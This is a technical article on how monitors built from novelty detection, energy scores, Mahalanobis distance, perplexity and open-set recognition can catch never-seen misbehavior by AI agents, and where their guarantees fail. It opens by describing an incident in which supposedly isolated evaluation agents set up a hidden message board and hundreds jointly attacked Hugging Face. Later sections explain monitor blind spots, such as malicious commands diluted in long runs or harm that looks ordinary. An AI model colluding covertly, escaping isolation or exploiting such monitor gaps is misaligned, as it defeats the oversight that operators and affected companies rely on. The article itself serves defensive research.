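# Coverage guarantees for detecting never-seen misbehavior in AI agents

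## What a detector of novel misbehavior can be asked to guarantee

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task on its own by reasoning in text, calling tools such as a command line or a web browser, and using the results to decide what to do next. Developers watch agents with monitors. One common kind is the guard model, a classifier that learns from labelled examples of safe and unsafe behavior. It does poorly on harm that resembles nothing in those examples. Novelty detection instead learns what ordinary behavior looks like and raises an alarm at anything far enough from it. Since it needs no examples of harm, it might catch harm that nobody has seen yet. It is harder to say how often it will do so, and whether anyone can prove a rate in advance.

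Such harm occurred in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym and meant each agent to work alone in an isolated virtual computer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents instead found a way to write to one another on an improvised message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in about five days, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

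OpenAI (2026) called the incident unprecedented, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thought it was possibly the first of its kind. Probably no labelled dataset held an example of hundreds of supposedly isolated agents organizing a joint attack on another company. The behaviors that made up the incident were less new, though. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message of this sort to May 12, during a training run, and researchers have known for a decade that AI systems cheat on their tests. So whether a behavior counts as novel depends partly on how finely we categorize behavior.

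Unusual activity did lead to the agents' discovery. According to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Hugging Face credited behavioral anomaly detection with catching the intrusion. At OpenAI, an alert about odd use of credentials started the investigation on July 19. But one success is little evidence of how often such detectors succeed. OpenAI was not running its monitors of agents' written reasoning on this evaluation, and it later found that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. In the same review, however, it had used hindsight to improve a monitor's ability to spot this behavior, so the finding is weak evidence about harm that nobody has studied yet.

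### From run to alarm

A detector starts from the record of a run, meaning one complete execution of a task. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, write a run of n steps as

T = {I, (r₁, a₁, o₁), (r₂, a₂, o₂), …, (rₙ, aₙ, oₙ)}

where I is the instruction and each step has a thought r, an action a and an observation o that comes back from the environment. The detector turns this record, or some part of it, into a single number, the score. Higher means more unusual. A simple score measures how badly a language model trained on ordinary runs predicts the text of the new one.

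No anomaly score is inherently correct. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) cite a 1969 definition of an outlier as a sample that appears to "deviate markedly" from the others. They point out that this leaves open how to measure deviation and how much deviation counts as marked. Two images can have similar pixels but depict very different things, and two agent runs can use nearly the same commands for different ends.

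The threshold settles how much is too much. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, worked with conversations and not with long agent runs, but the procedure is the same. They scored a held-out set of safe conversations and chose the threshold t so that

P(S(x) > t) = α

for a safe conversation x from that set, where S(x) is its score and α is the share of false alarms they were willing to accept. They took α = 1%. With 2,160 safe conversations in the set, about 22 of them lie above the threshold. From then on, any conversation that scores above t raises an alarm.

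This step uses no harmful examples, which is why the method can work for harm nobody has seen. It does need reference data that are actually ordinary. Salehi and colleagues use this requirement to distinguish novelty detection, which assumes a clean set of normal examples, from anomaly detection, which allows for a few abnormal ones mixed in. The difference could matter a good deal for agents. If OpenAI had calibrated a detector on its unfiltered training runs from June, the "normal" data would have included runs in which agents used a secret message board, and the detector would have been less likely to flag the same behavior in July.

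### Rare harm and many false alarms

Three rates describe how a detector performs. The false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary runs that it flags. The detection rate is the share of misbehaving runs that it flags, and the miss rate is the share of misbehaving runs that it doesn't. Precision is the share of alarms that are real. It most directly affects the person who has to answer the alarms, and it also depends on how common misbehavior is, which is outside the detector.

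Suppose an operator has a million runs, of which 100 are harmful. The detector has a false-alarm rate of 1% and a detection rate of 50%. It catches 50 harmful runs. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is about 10,000 false alarms. Only one alarm in 200 is real. In general, if p is the share of runs that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

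and when p is tiny, f dominates the result. The same million runs under other settings:

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Harmful runs caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 50 | about 10,000 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 100% | 100 | about 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 50 | about 1,000 | 5% |
| 0.01% | 50% | 50 | about 100 | 33% |

A perfect detection rate merely doubles the precision. Cutting false alarms a hundredfold multiplies it by more than sixty.

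People who build detectors for computer break-ins have long known this. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small site with a million log records a day and two daily intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if a detector catches every intrusion, its false-alarm rate must be about 1 in 100,000 records for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would then care about an alarm. He acknowledged that these frequencies were assumed, but the same arithmetic applies to any rare event.

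False alarms also take up responders' time. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects its responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If each of the 10,000 false alarms in the example took that half hour, the operator would need 5,000 hours of work to find 50 harmful runs. A detector that is useless for alerting people directly may still be a decent first filter if its alarms go first to a cheaper check, such as another AI model that reads the whole run. The flagged runs are only 1% of the traffic, and harm is about fifty times as common among them as in the traffic overall.

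### Unusual is not the same as harmful

All this treats the detector as if it looked for harm. It looks for rarity, and the two come apart:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary-looking** | A coding agent fixes a failing test, runs the test suite and reports the result. | A coding agent adds a login page in the usual style and leaves out one security check. |
| **Unusual** | An agent opens the same file nine times in a loop, then finishes the job correctly. | Agents leave one another messages in the folder names of a software store and plan a break-in. |

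Liu and colleagues would classify the looping agent's behavior as process inefficiency. They count this as an anomaly because a shorter run would have reached the same result. It wastes computing time but need not hurt anyone. Feng and colleagues tested a detector on unusual but harmless material, using safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili, a language that the detector's reference data did not cover. A guard model alone flagged none of them. When they added a measure of how far a conversation's internal representation lies from the training data, the combination wrongly flagged 98.4%. This sort of mistake is fairly easy to fix once somebody notices it. Adding just 20 Swahili conversations to the reference data cut the figure to 7.6%.

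Harm that looks ordinary has no such remedy. If harmful runs get the same spread of scores as ordinary runs, the detector flags both at the same rate, so a 1% false-alarm rate means a 1% detection rate. Lowering the threshold raises both rates equally until the detector flags everything. Feng and colleagues came close to this result in their tests with insecure code, where the best of their monitors built on one mid-sized model caught 1.8%.

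What counts as ordinary depends on the score, so a better score can sometimes reveal misbehavior that looked ordinary before. An agent that forwards a customer's emails to a stranger looks normal if the score is based only on which tools the agent used, but unusual if the score also includes the recipient. However, the record of a run does not always contain the difference between acceptable behavior and misbehavior. Sending a file to an outside accountant is fine if the client agreed to it and a breach if the client did not. If the client agreed by phone, the record looks the same as it would without the agreement. A monitor needs some knowledge of what is harmful or permitted to tell the two runs apart, and no measure of rarity provides that knowledge.

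The hope that abuse will show up as abnormal use is older than AI agents. Axelsson traces it to a report by James P. Anderson from around 1980 about the "masquerader", a person working in somebody else's account. It suited that case because a masquerader's activity is, by definition, added to the owner's, so one may expect unusual hours, volumes or files. An agent that goes wrong in the middle of its assigned task need not produce any of these signs. For agents, the link between unusual and harmful is an assumption that may hold for some kinds of harm and fail for others.

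### Three questions for any guarantee

A detector's guarantee is a statement about probability, and it is of little use unless we know which error it bounds, what the probability is taken over, and what conditions must hold between calibration and deployment. Feng and colleagues' 1% threshold is a good test case.

The guarantee bounds the false alarm rate but not the miss rate. The researchers measured detection rates on seven kinds of failure that they had kept out of the training data, but those results give no bound for other kinds.

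The probability is an average over safe conversations from one particular source, so it can hide large differences between groups of users. If 2% of an agent's users write in Swahili, and the detector flags 40% of their harmless runs and 0.2% of everybody else's, the overall false-alarm rate is still 1%. The rates also depend on the unit counted. Axelsson counted log records, and counting runs or whole incidents would give different rates for the same detector. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were reading each other's messages, so their runs were closer to one event than to 700 separate trials. A detection rate of 50% over runs could mean that half the runs in every such attack raise an alarm, in which case someone will surely notice, or that the detector misses half of the attacks completely.

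Specifying what the probability is taken over is even harder for the miss rate. A detection rate for novel misbehavior in general would have to average over kinds of misbehavior that nobody has seen and that therefore cannot be sampled.

The runs on which the operator sets the threshold must also be like the ordinary runs that come later in deployment. The usual technical form of this condition is exchangeability, which means that the order of the data carries no information. It fails when the operator gives the agent a new tool, swaps in a new model or takes on customers with different tasks. The Swahili test broke the condition on purpose, and the false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 98.4%. Novel misbehavior breaks it by definition, because the calibration data do not contain that kind of behavior. A guarantee that depends on this condition therefore does not cover the runs that the detector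 is meant to catch.

### Two senses of "coverage"

Much of the work on provable thresholds comes from conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that rank a new score among the calibration scores. Its central term is "coverage", which in work on detection means the share of ordinary cases that the detector accepts as ordinary, so 99% coverage means a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. Readers from security or insurance will probably misread "99% coverage of misbehavior" as meaning that the detector catches 99% of the misbehavior.

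The gap between the two readings can be arbitrarily wide. Suppose a detector ignores the run, draws its score uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and raises an alarm above 0.99. It has exactly 99% coverage in the conformal sense, and this stays true however the agents, tools or users change. It also misses 99% of all harm. In the example of a million runs, it passes about 989,900 of the 999,900 ordinary runs, as a good detector with the same threshold rule would, but catches on average only one of the 100 harmful ones.

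## Energy scores and other measures of unfamiliarity

As the random detector shows, a threshold is only as good as the score it is applied to. Most scores in use come from a model trained for a different task, such as sorting photographs or flagging unsafe chats. The energy score, one of the best known, needs no retraining and no examples of novelty, so a developer can add it to an existing classifier with almost no extra work.

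### From a classifier's outputs to an energy

A classifier with K classes turns an input x into K numbers f₁(x), …, f_K(x), one per class, known as logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities that sum to 1:

p(y | x) = exp(f_y(x)) / Σ exp(f_i(x))

The usual baseline detector takes the largest of these probabilities, the softmax confidence, and treats low confidence as a sign of novelty. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed using the denominator instead:

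E(x) = −T log Σ exp(f_i(x)/T)

T is a positive constant called the temperature, with a recommended value of 1. The largest logit usually dominates the sum, so the energy is roughly minus the largest logit. Energy is low for an input that strongly resembles some known class and high for one that resembles none of them.

Take a classifier with two classes and two inputs, one with logits (10, 0) and one with logits (5, −5). The gap between the logits is 10 in both cases, so the softmax confidence is 99.995% for both. The energies are about −10 and −5. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, while energy also depends on their overall level. With T = 1 the two are linked by

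log(softmax confidence) = E(x) + f_max(x)

where f_max is the largest logit. Familiar inputs tend to have a lower energy and a higher top logit, so the two terms partly cancel, and Liu, Owens and colleagues argue that softmax confidence loses useful information this way. In their example, a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, was 100% confident about one of its own kind of photographs and 99% confident about a picture of a house number. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

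The name comes from physics, where states of lower energy are more probable. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give a clean derivation of the link to probability. With T = 1, define a joint density over inputs and labels as

p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the total equal 1. Summing over the labels and taking logarithms gives

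−log p(x) = E(x) + log Z

Nobody can compute Z in practice, because it is an integral over every possible input. But Z is the same for every input, so ranking inputs by energy also ranks them by how improbable they are under this density. Researchers still interpret the energy score this way. For example, *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes it as "directly related to the probability of the input sample".

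### Why the energy is not a probability

The algebra is correct, but p(x) here is just the density that the logits define. Nothing so far makes it resemble the density of the training data.

Adding any function g(x) to all K logits multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(g(x)), which cancels. The class probabilities stay the same, and so does the training loss, which depends only on them, but the energy changes from E(x) to E(x) − g(x). For example, changing the logits from (10, 0) to (5, −5) means g = −5, which raises the energy by 5 and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Two networks could therefore assign the same probabilities to every input and still rank the inputs in opposite orders of energy. Because both networks would have the same loss, ordinary classifier training does not fix the level of the energy.

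Liu, Owens and colleagues reply, in effect, that training lowers the energy of familiar inputs anyway, since each step raises the logit of the correct class. This is only partly right, because the same step lowers the other logits. The gradient with respect to the logits sums to zero, so the step spreads the logits apart without changing their average. The energy does fall as the correct logit rises above the others, which probably explains much of the score's success. But this means that energy in practice measures something close to the classifier's confidence, plus a level that depends on the details of the network and its training.

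*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) points to a related problem. Some classes get systematically larger logits than others, whatever the image shows. *TriScore* subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy.

A more thorough remedy is to train the energy directly. Liu, Owens and colleagues add a penalty to the classifier's loss:

mean over familiar inputs of max(0, E(x) − m_in)² + mean over outliers of max(0, m_out − E(x))²

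The first term penalizes familiar inputs whose energy is above a limit m_in, and the second penalizes outliers whose energy is below a limit m_out. Adding g(x) to the logits now changes the loss, so training constrains the energy level, but only on the familiar data and the chosen outliers. The developer has to find outliers that resemble future novel inputs.

### How well energy has worked

The 2020 experiments used a network trained on CIFAR-10 and six sets of unfamiliar images, including textures, house numbers and scenes. Liu, Owens and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector flagged 5% of familiar images. On average, softmax confidence missed 51.0% of the unfamiliar images and energy missed 33.0%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, softmax confidence missed 80.4% and energy missed 73.6%. Energy training, which used outliers from a large collection of web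 images, reduced energy's miss rate to 3.3% on CIFAR-10 and 47.6% on CIFAR-100.

A second common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose only from 90.9% for softmax to 91.9% for untrained energy, although the miss rate fell by 18 points. So a high AUROC is a poor guide to the miss rate at a given threshold.

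Energy scores have not consistently outperformed softmax scores. Gursoy and Mansard tested 15 existing scores on four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) used a network that classifies apple leaves as healthy or as having one of four diseases, and tested it on pictures of cars, textures and flowers.

| AUROC | Softmax confidence | Energy, no extra training |
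|---|---|---|
| Liu, Owens and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 91.9% |
| Liu, Owens and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 75.5% | 79.6% |
| Gursoy and Mansard, ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 82.7% |
| Gursoy and Mansard, RegNet | 87.1% | 92.1% |
| Gursoy and Mansard, Swin-T | 81.5% | 77.3% |
| Gursoy and Mansard, ViT-B/16 | 79.8% | 70.7% |
| Shah, leaves against cars | 48.2% | 51.6% |
| Shah, leaves against textures | 77.5% | 77.7% |
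| Shah, leaves against flowers | 41.5% | 40.4% |

In the ImageNet test, the energy score comes out ahead on the two convolutional networks but behind on the two transformers, the family that language models also belong to. With the apple-leaf detector, it does worse than chance on flowers, meaning that it tended to rate flowers as more familiar than apple leaves. After energy training with 1,600 outlier photographs, the detector reached an AUROC of 94% to 95% on all three sets, and its accuracy on leaves fell by about one point.

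Other recent comparisons are just as mixed. *Open Horizons* (2025) found energy the most consistent score across three networks, but its AUROC ranged from 65% on one to 87% on another, so the choice of network mattered far more than the choice of score. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compared softmax confidence, the largest logit and energy, and each came first on a different network. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) reports three comparisons, each averaged over five test sets. Energy had an AUROC of 88%, 57% and 83%, while a score based on distance to the nearest training examples had 89%, 87% and 69%. A score chosen from one of these comparisons could easily be the worst in another.

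### A blind spot in the last layer

Energy has another weakness, which better training of the level does not remove. *FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that most classifiers compute their logits as a linear function of a list of internal features, f(x) = Wᵀh(x). If the network has 128 features and 10 classes, the features can change in at least 118 independent directions without changing any logit, and hence without changing the energy. An unfamiliar input whose features differ from a familiar one's only along these directions gets the same score. A guard model with two outputs and 4,000 features would have at least 3,998 such directions.

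Some of the remaining directions are nearly invisible too. A shift of length d outside the invisible directions changes the logits by at least d·σ_min, where σ_min is the smallest singular value of W (roughly, how much W stretches the direction it stretches least). If σ_min is tiny, a large shift in the features can barely change the energy.

The proposed remedy is an extra linear layer that reduces the number of features, together with a training penalty when σ_min is small. Isaac-Medina and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, starting from a method that trains the energy on artificial outliers. Reducing 128 features to 96 and adding the penalty cut the method's average miss rate, again with 5% false alarms, from 33.3% to 25.5%. Reducing them to 10 without the penalty raised the miss rate to 37.2%, even though the final layer then had no invisible directions left. Two consecutive linear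 layers are equivalent to one, so at least 118 directions among the original 128 features still have no effect on the logits. The extra layer only discards the information one step earlier. The gain at 96 features more likely comes from how the extra layer changes training.

This proves that an input can have an ordinary energy even when its representation inside the network is plainly different, but it doesn't prove that real inputs often fall into this blind spot.

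### Mahalanobis distance and perplexity

Two other scores are now in use on language models, and each avoids one of energy's problems.

Mahalanobis distance works on the internal features, so it does not lose what the last layer ignores. Feng and colleagues ran safe conversations through a guard model, recorded the activations of its final hidden layer, and computed their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The score of a new conversation with activations h is

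D(x) = √( (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) )

Mahalanobis distance is distance from the mean, with each direction measured in units of its normal spread. A difference of 1 counts as ten units in a feature that usually varies by 0.1, but as 0.2 units in one that usually varies by 5. For classifiers with several classes, a common version computes one mean per class and takes the distance to the nearest. *MahaVar* (2026) is a variant that also uses how much the distances differ between classes. In a comparison on images that included energy, it had the best overall results on two transformer networks.

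Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words) it is

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}) )

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing evenly among 20. Feng and colleagues first trained a model to predict safe conversations, so that a high perplexity would indicate a conversation unlike them. Adding g(x) to the logits doesn't change perplexity, because perplexity uses normalized probabilities. Unlike energy, perplexity comes from a probability distribution over texts that training fits to the data.

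Perplexity depends on the average loss across all tokens, so a few unusual tokens may barely change it. Feng and colleagues found that it worked well on flattery, where unusual words run through the whole reply, and poorly where only a few tokens were out of place, as when an assistant lies about the result of a function call. Long agent runs make this worse. Suppose a run has 10,000 tokens, of which 50 form a malicious command with an average loss of 5, while the rest have an average loss of 1. The command raises the run's average loss from 1 to 1.02 and its perplexity from 2.72 to 2.77. Normal variation between tasks would almost certainly hide that. Scoring each step separately avoids the dilution, but the detector then makes hundreds of comparisons per run, each of which could raise a false alarm.

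### What energy would mean for an agent

An agent's monitor has two obvious sources of logits. One is a guard model, where the free level of the energy can make the detector flag the wrong runs. Suppose a guard outputs a single number s, and the probability that the run is unsafe is 1/(1 + exp(−s)). A programmer can write the two logits as (s, 0) or as (s/2, −s/2) without changing the probabilities. With the first choice, the energy is −log(1 + exp(s)), which is the logarithm of the probability that the run is safe. A detector that flags high energy would therefore raise alarms on the runs with the lowest probability of being unsafe. With the second choice, the energy is highest at s = 0, where safe and unsafe are equally probable, and it ranks runs exactly as softmax confidence does.

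Feng and colleagues did not test energy, so their benchmark offers no evidence on it. The closest evidence comes from *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which tested energy on a text classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At a threshold that flags 5% of familiar sentence pairs, energy missed 95.0% of pairs from a set based on image captions, the same share that flagging 5% of pairs at random would miss, and 88.3% of pairs from a set based on Wikipedia questions.

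The other source is the agent's own language model, which produces one logit for every token in its vocabulary each time it predicts the next token. One could compute an energy at each position and average it over the run. Several works use scores of this sort, but for other purposes:

- *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) uses minus the logit of the token that actually appears to rank scientific hypotheses, and reports better rankings than from asking a model to judge them.
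- *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) subtracts a multiple of the model's uncertainty from its prediction loss, to find out whether a text was in the training data.
- *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) computes an "energy" from a small language model's activations. It is a different quantity, nearly uncorrelated with both the model's uncertainty (0.09) and Mahalanobis distance (−0.07), and one of its tests was to recognize text full of typing errors.

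These results make it plausible that next-token outputs contain usable information about familiarity. They are not evidence that energy catches agents that misbehave.

### Are these scores measuring the wrong thing?

Li and colleagues think that no better scoring formula will fix the problem. Softmax confidence and energy measure a classifier's confidence in its label, and Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual an input's features are. None of these is a measure of whether the input comes from a different source, and training a classifier only on known classes does nothing to make it keep the information needed to determine that.

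A network trained on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks classified them correctly 95% of the time. Telling cats from airplanes and trucks does not require any feature that separates cats from dogs, and when the network was shown dogs, their features almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. Mahalanobis distance was barely better than guessing at detecting the dogs as unfamiliar, with an AUROC of 53.7%. In a separate test, a smaller network trained only on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks, as confidently as it did real trucks.

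A classifier can also have low confidence on familiar inputs. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so a good classifier is rightly unsure which label to give. The scores based on logits barely separated these photographs from pictures of unknown classes, with an AUROC of about 60%. A guard model is likely to have the same trouble with ordinary conversations on borderline subjects, such as a nurse's questions about lethal doses.

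To find out how much a better formula could help, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the internal features of four ImageNet networks. They gave it labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which no real novelty detector would have. Even so, it could not cleanly separate the two on the hard test sets. With a far larger network, pretrained on internet-scale data, its AUROC on the hardest set was still more than 5 points short of perfect. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is a bit strong, since a nonlinear classifier might separate the same features better, and a different network would have different features. But a detector with no unfamiliar examples is unlikely to get close to the oracle.

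A second experiment seems more damaging. When Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to choose the most useful directions among the features, detection by Mahalanobis distance improved by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one kind of novelty worsened detection of other kinds. The features often contained the information needed for detection, but a developer could not have known in advance which directions to use.

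Perplexity does not escape the critique, even though it comes from a real probability distribution. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is novel are proportional to

p(x | novel) / p(x | familiar)

A model of familiar data supplies only the denominator of the ratio between novel and familiar densities. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar data follow a bell curve around 0 and novel data follow the same curve around 2. Scoring by the true density of the familiar data flags both tails, though the novel data lie to the right, and the AUROC works out to about 86%. Scoring by a badly wrong model centered far to the left ranks points by how far right they are, which raises the AUROC to about 92%, the best possible. A better model of ordinary behavior can therefore be a worse detector, and choosing an error that helps would require knowing something about the novel data.

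These scores have produced some good results. Energy training missed only 3.3% of unfamiliar images on CIFAR-10, and in Shah's test it worked on cars, textures and flowers that it had never trained on. Larger networks also help. In Li and colleagues' own figures, energy's miss rate on the hardest of their ImageNet test sets was roughly 80% for a standard network and 47% for the largest. A score can be useful even if it doesn't measure the intended property, as long as what it does measure usually accompanies that property.

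Many of the best results come from tests in which the novel data look nothing like the familiar data, or in which the training outliers resemble the test outliers. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the training outliers. The network then recognized bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* attributes one inflated gain to differences between datasets rather than to novelty. Misbehaving agents often use the same tools and prose as well-behaved ones, so they resemble the familiar data more closely than the novel data in many of these tests do.

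Feng and colleagues saw signs of this in a guard model. Familiar conversations lay mostly along one line in its activations, running from safe to unsafe. Mahalanobis distance helped least with the kinds of misbehavior that also fell along that line. They suspected that the model's features had merged cases it never had to distinguish in training. On present evidence, these scores are worth including as one part of a monitor, but the critique is right that nothing in their design makes them respond to a new kind of harm.

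### A score ranks runs and bounds no error

Doubling every score, or replacing each with its exponential, changes the numbers but not the order of the runs, so the detection rates that thresholds can achieve stay the same. An energy of −7 therefore doesn't correspond to any particular chance that a run is novel or harmful, and its meaning may change between versions of a model. If retraining raises all of a guard's logits by 5, the guard's judgments stay the same, but every energy drops by 5 and the old threshold may flag nothing.

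We can estimate a score's false-alarm rate only by comparing it with the scores of ordinary runs from the same model. Conformal tests make this comparison rigorous. It can't give us a miss rate, because the scores of ordinary runs don't limit where the scores of a new kind of misbehavior will fall. When scores were computed from the features of the cat and truck network, those of the unfamiliar inputs fell right in the middle of the cats' scores.

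## Open-set recognition and its limit on accepted space

An ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of the classes it has learned, so one trained on dogs, birds and frogs will put a raccoon into one of those three. Open-set recognition is the problem of building a classifier that identifies the known classes and rejects everything else. *Managing the unknown* (Barcina-Blanco, Lobo and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes it from novelty detection, which only has to separate old from new, whereas an open-set classifier has labels for the known classes and must also tell them apart. The field offers a proof about inputs nobody has seen, which energy scores don't provide. The proof limits how much of the space of possible inputs the classifier accepts as known.

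### Open space and its risk

*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gave the first formal definition of open-set recognition. It starts with classifiers that use a plane to separate dogs from other animals. Such a classifier labels everything on one side of the plane a dog, however far it lies from any dog in the training data, so it accepts an infinite region based on a small cluster of points.

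To measure this excess, Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, draw a ball of radius r around every training example x₁, …, x_N. Open space is whatever lies outside all the balls:

O = S_o − (B_r(x₁) ∪ … ∪ B_r(x_N))

S_o is one very large ball that contains all the training examples and keeps the volumes finite. Let f(x) be 1 where the classifier accepts x as a member of a known class and 0 where it does not. The open space risk is then

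R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_{S_o} f(x) dx

Open space risk is the share of the accepted volume that lies in open space. If a classifier accepts a region of volume 40, and the balls cover 10 of it, the risk is 75%. If the classifier shrinks the region to 12 and still accepts everything in the balls, the risk falls to 17%.

A classifier that accepted only a speck around one training example would have no open space risk, but it would be useless. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open-set recognition as minimizing a sum,

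R_O(f) + λ·R_E(f)

where R_E is the error on labelled training data and λ sets how much that error matters. Neither λ nor r has a natural value. Doubling r moves part of open space into the balls and lowers the risk, although the classifier has not changed.

### Confidence that falls with distance

*Compact abating probability*, introduced in *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition* (2014), is a way to keep this risk low. In models with this property, the probability that an input belongs to a class falls as the input moves away from the known data. If that probability falls to zero, a model with any threshold above zero accepts inputs only within a bounded region.

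For example, suppose a classifier's confidence is exp(−d), where d is the distance to the nearest training example. If it accepts only inputs with confidence above 5%, they all have d below about 3. If open space begins at a distance of r = 3 from the training examples, none of the accepted region lies in it. If r = 1, the threshold has to rise to 37% for the same result.

Bendale and Boult proved that this also works for weighted sums of such models, as long as no weight is negative. Every level of open space risk, including zero, can be achieved with some threshold. They warn that the classifier may generalize little or not at all at the zero-risk threshold, accepting hardly anything beyond its training examples. A monitor with that threshold would raise an alarm on most ordinary runs.

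Several common scores do not meet the condition. Softmax confidence approaches 100% as one logit grows, no matter how far the input is from the data, and energy has the same problem. When the last layer is linear, doubling the features roughly doubles the logits, so an input with a positive logit looks increasingly familiar as its features grow. Mahalanobis distance meets the condition because the points within a given distance of the mean form an ellipsoid.

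### OpenMax, step by step

In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) applied the idea to a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 ImageNet classes. Their method, OpenMax, replaces the softmax function and uses the network's whole list of logits, which they call the activation vector. A photograph of a hammerhead shark raises the logits for hammerheads, other sharks and whales, but not for baseballs. An image from outside the known classes may get a high hammerhead logit without the rest of this pattern.

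1. For each class, average the activation vectors of the training images that the network classified correctly.
2. Measure how far each of those images lies from its class average. Take the largest distances (they used 20) and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for extreme values. The fit gives a function W(d) that is near 0 at typical distances and approaches 1 far beyond them. It estimates the probability that an input at distance d is an outlier for the class.
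3. For a new input, rank the classes by logit. Multiply the logit of the i-th class among the top α (they used 10) by ω = 1 − ((α − i)/α)·W(d), where d is the distance to that class's average.
4. Add up everything that step 3 removed and make it the logit of an extra class, "unknown". Then apply softmax to all the logits.
5. Reject the input if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a threshold ε.

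(The printed formula in step 3 has 1 − W(d) where W(d) should be. That would penalize the inputs closest to the average, contrary to the accompanying explanation.)

Suppose there are ten classes and an input has logits of 10, 4 and eight zeros. Softmax gives the first class a probability of 99.7%, however far the input is from that class's average. OpenMax takes this distance into account. Assume the input is far from the second class's average, so W = 1 for that class. If the input is close to the first class's average, with W = 0.05, the first logit drops only to 9.55 and the "unknown" logit is 3.65, so OpenMax accepts the first class with a probability of 99.7%. If the input is far from that average, with W = 0.9, the first logit drops to 1.9 and the "unknown" logit is 11.3, so OpenMax rejects the input.

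Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 images. Of these, 50,000 belonged to known classes, 15,000 came from 360 categories the network had not learned, and 15,000 were synthetic "fooling" images, which look meaningless to people but which networks classify with high confidence. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images (about 4% of the total) correctly than softmax with its best threshold. It did worst on new classes that resembled known ones, such as an unfamiliar kind of shark.

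OpenMax's advantage over softmax confidence has not held up well. *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (2025) compared the two on animal photographs. OpenMax had an AUROC of 92.5% against 93.1% for softmax confidence on African wildlife, and 91.6% against 91.2% on Swedish wildlife.

### What the OpenMax theorem covers

Under the 2015 theorem, OpenMax meets the formal definition of an open-set recognition function because a threshold on the probability of "unknown" limits open space risk, measured in the space of activation vectors. The proof applies the 2014 theorems, using the fact that W rises with distance.

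This proof seems to have a gap. W rises with distance, but step 4 multiplies it by the logits, which can be negative. Take ten classes, α = 10, and an input very far from every class average, with a logit of 100 for one class and −100 for the other nine. W is 1 for every class. The top logit falls to 10, but the amounts removed sum to 90 − 360 = −270, so "unknown" gets almost no probability and OpenMax accepts the input. Moving further out in the same direction strengthens the acceptance, so the accepted region is unbounded. A simple repair is to reject any input for which the top class's W exceeds a fixed limit. The accepted region then lies within a finite set of balls around the class averages.

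Even with this repair, the bound holds only for activation vectors. Bendale and Boult's 2014 paper shows how to carry a bound back through a linear transformation, but a deep network is not linear. A small region of activation space may correspond to a wide variety of images or agent runs. Because OpenMax works on logits, it also can't detect differences that the last layer discards, a limit it shares with the energy score.

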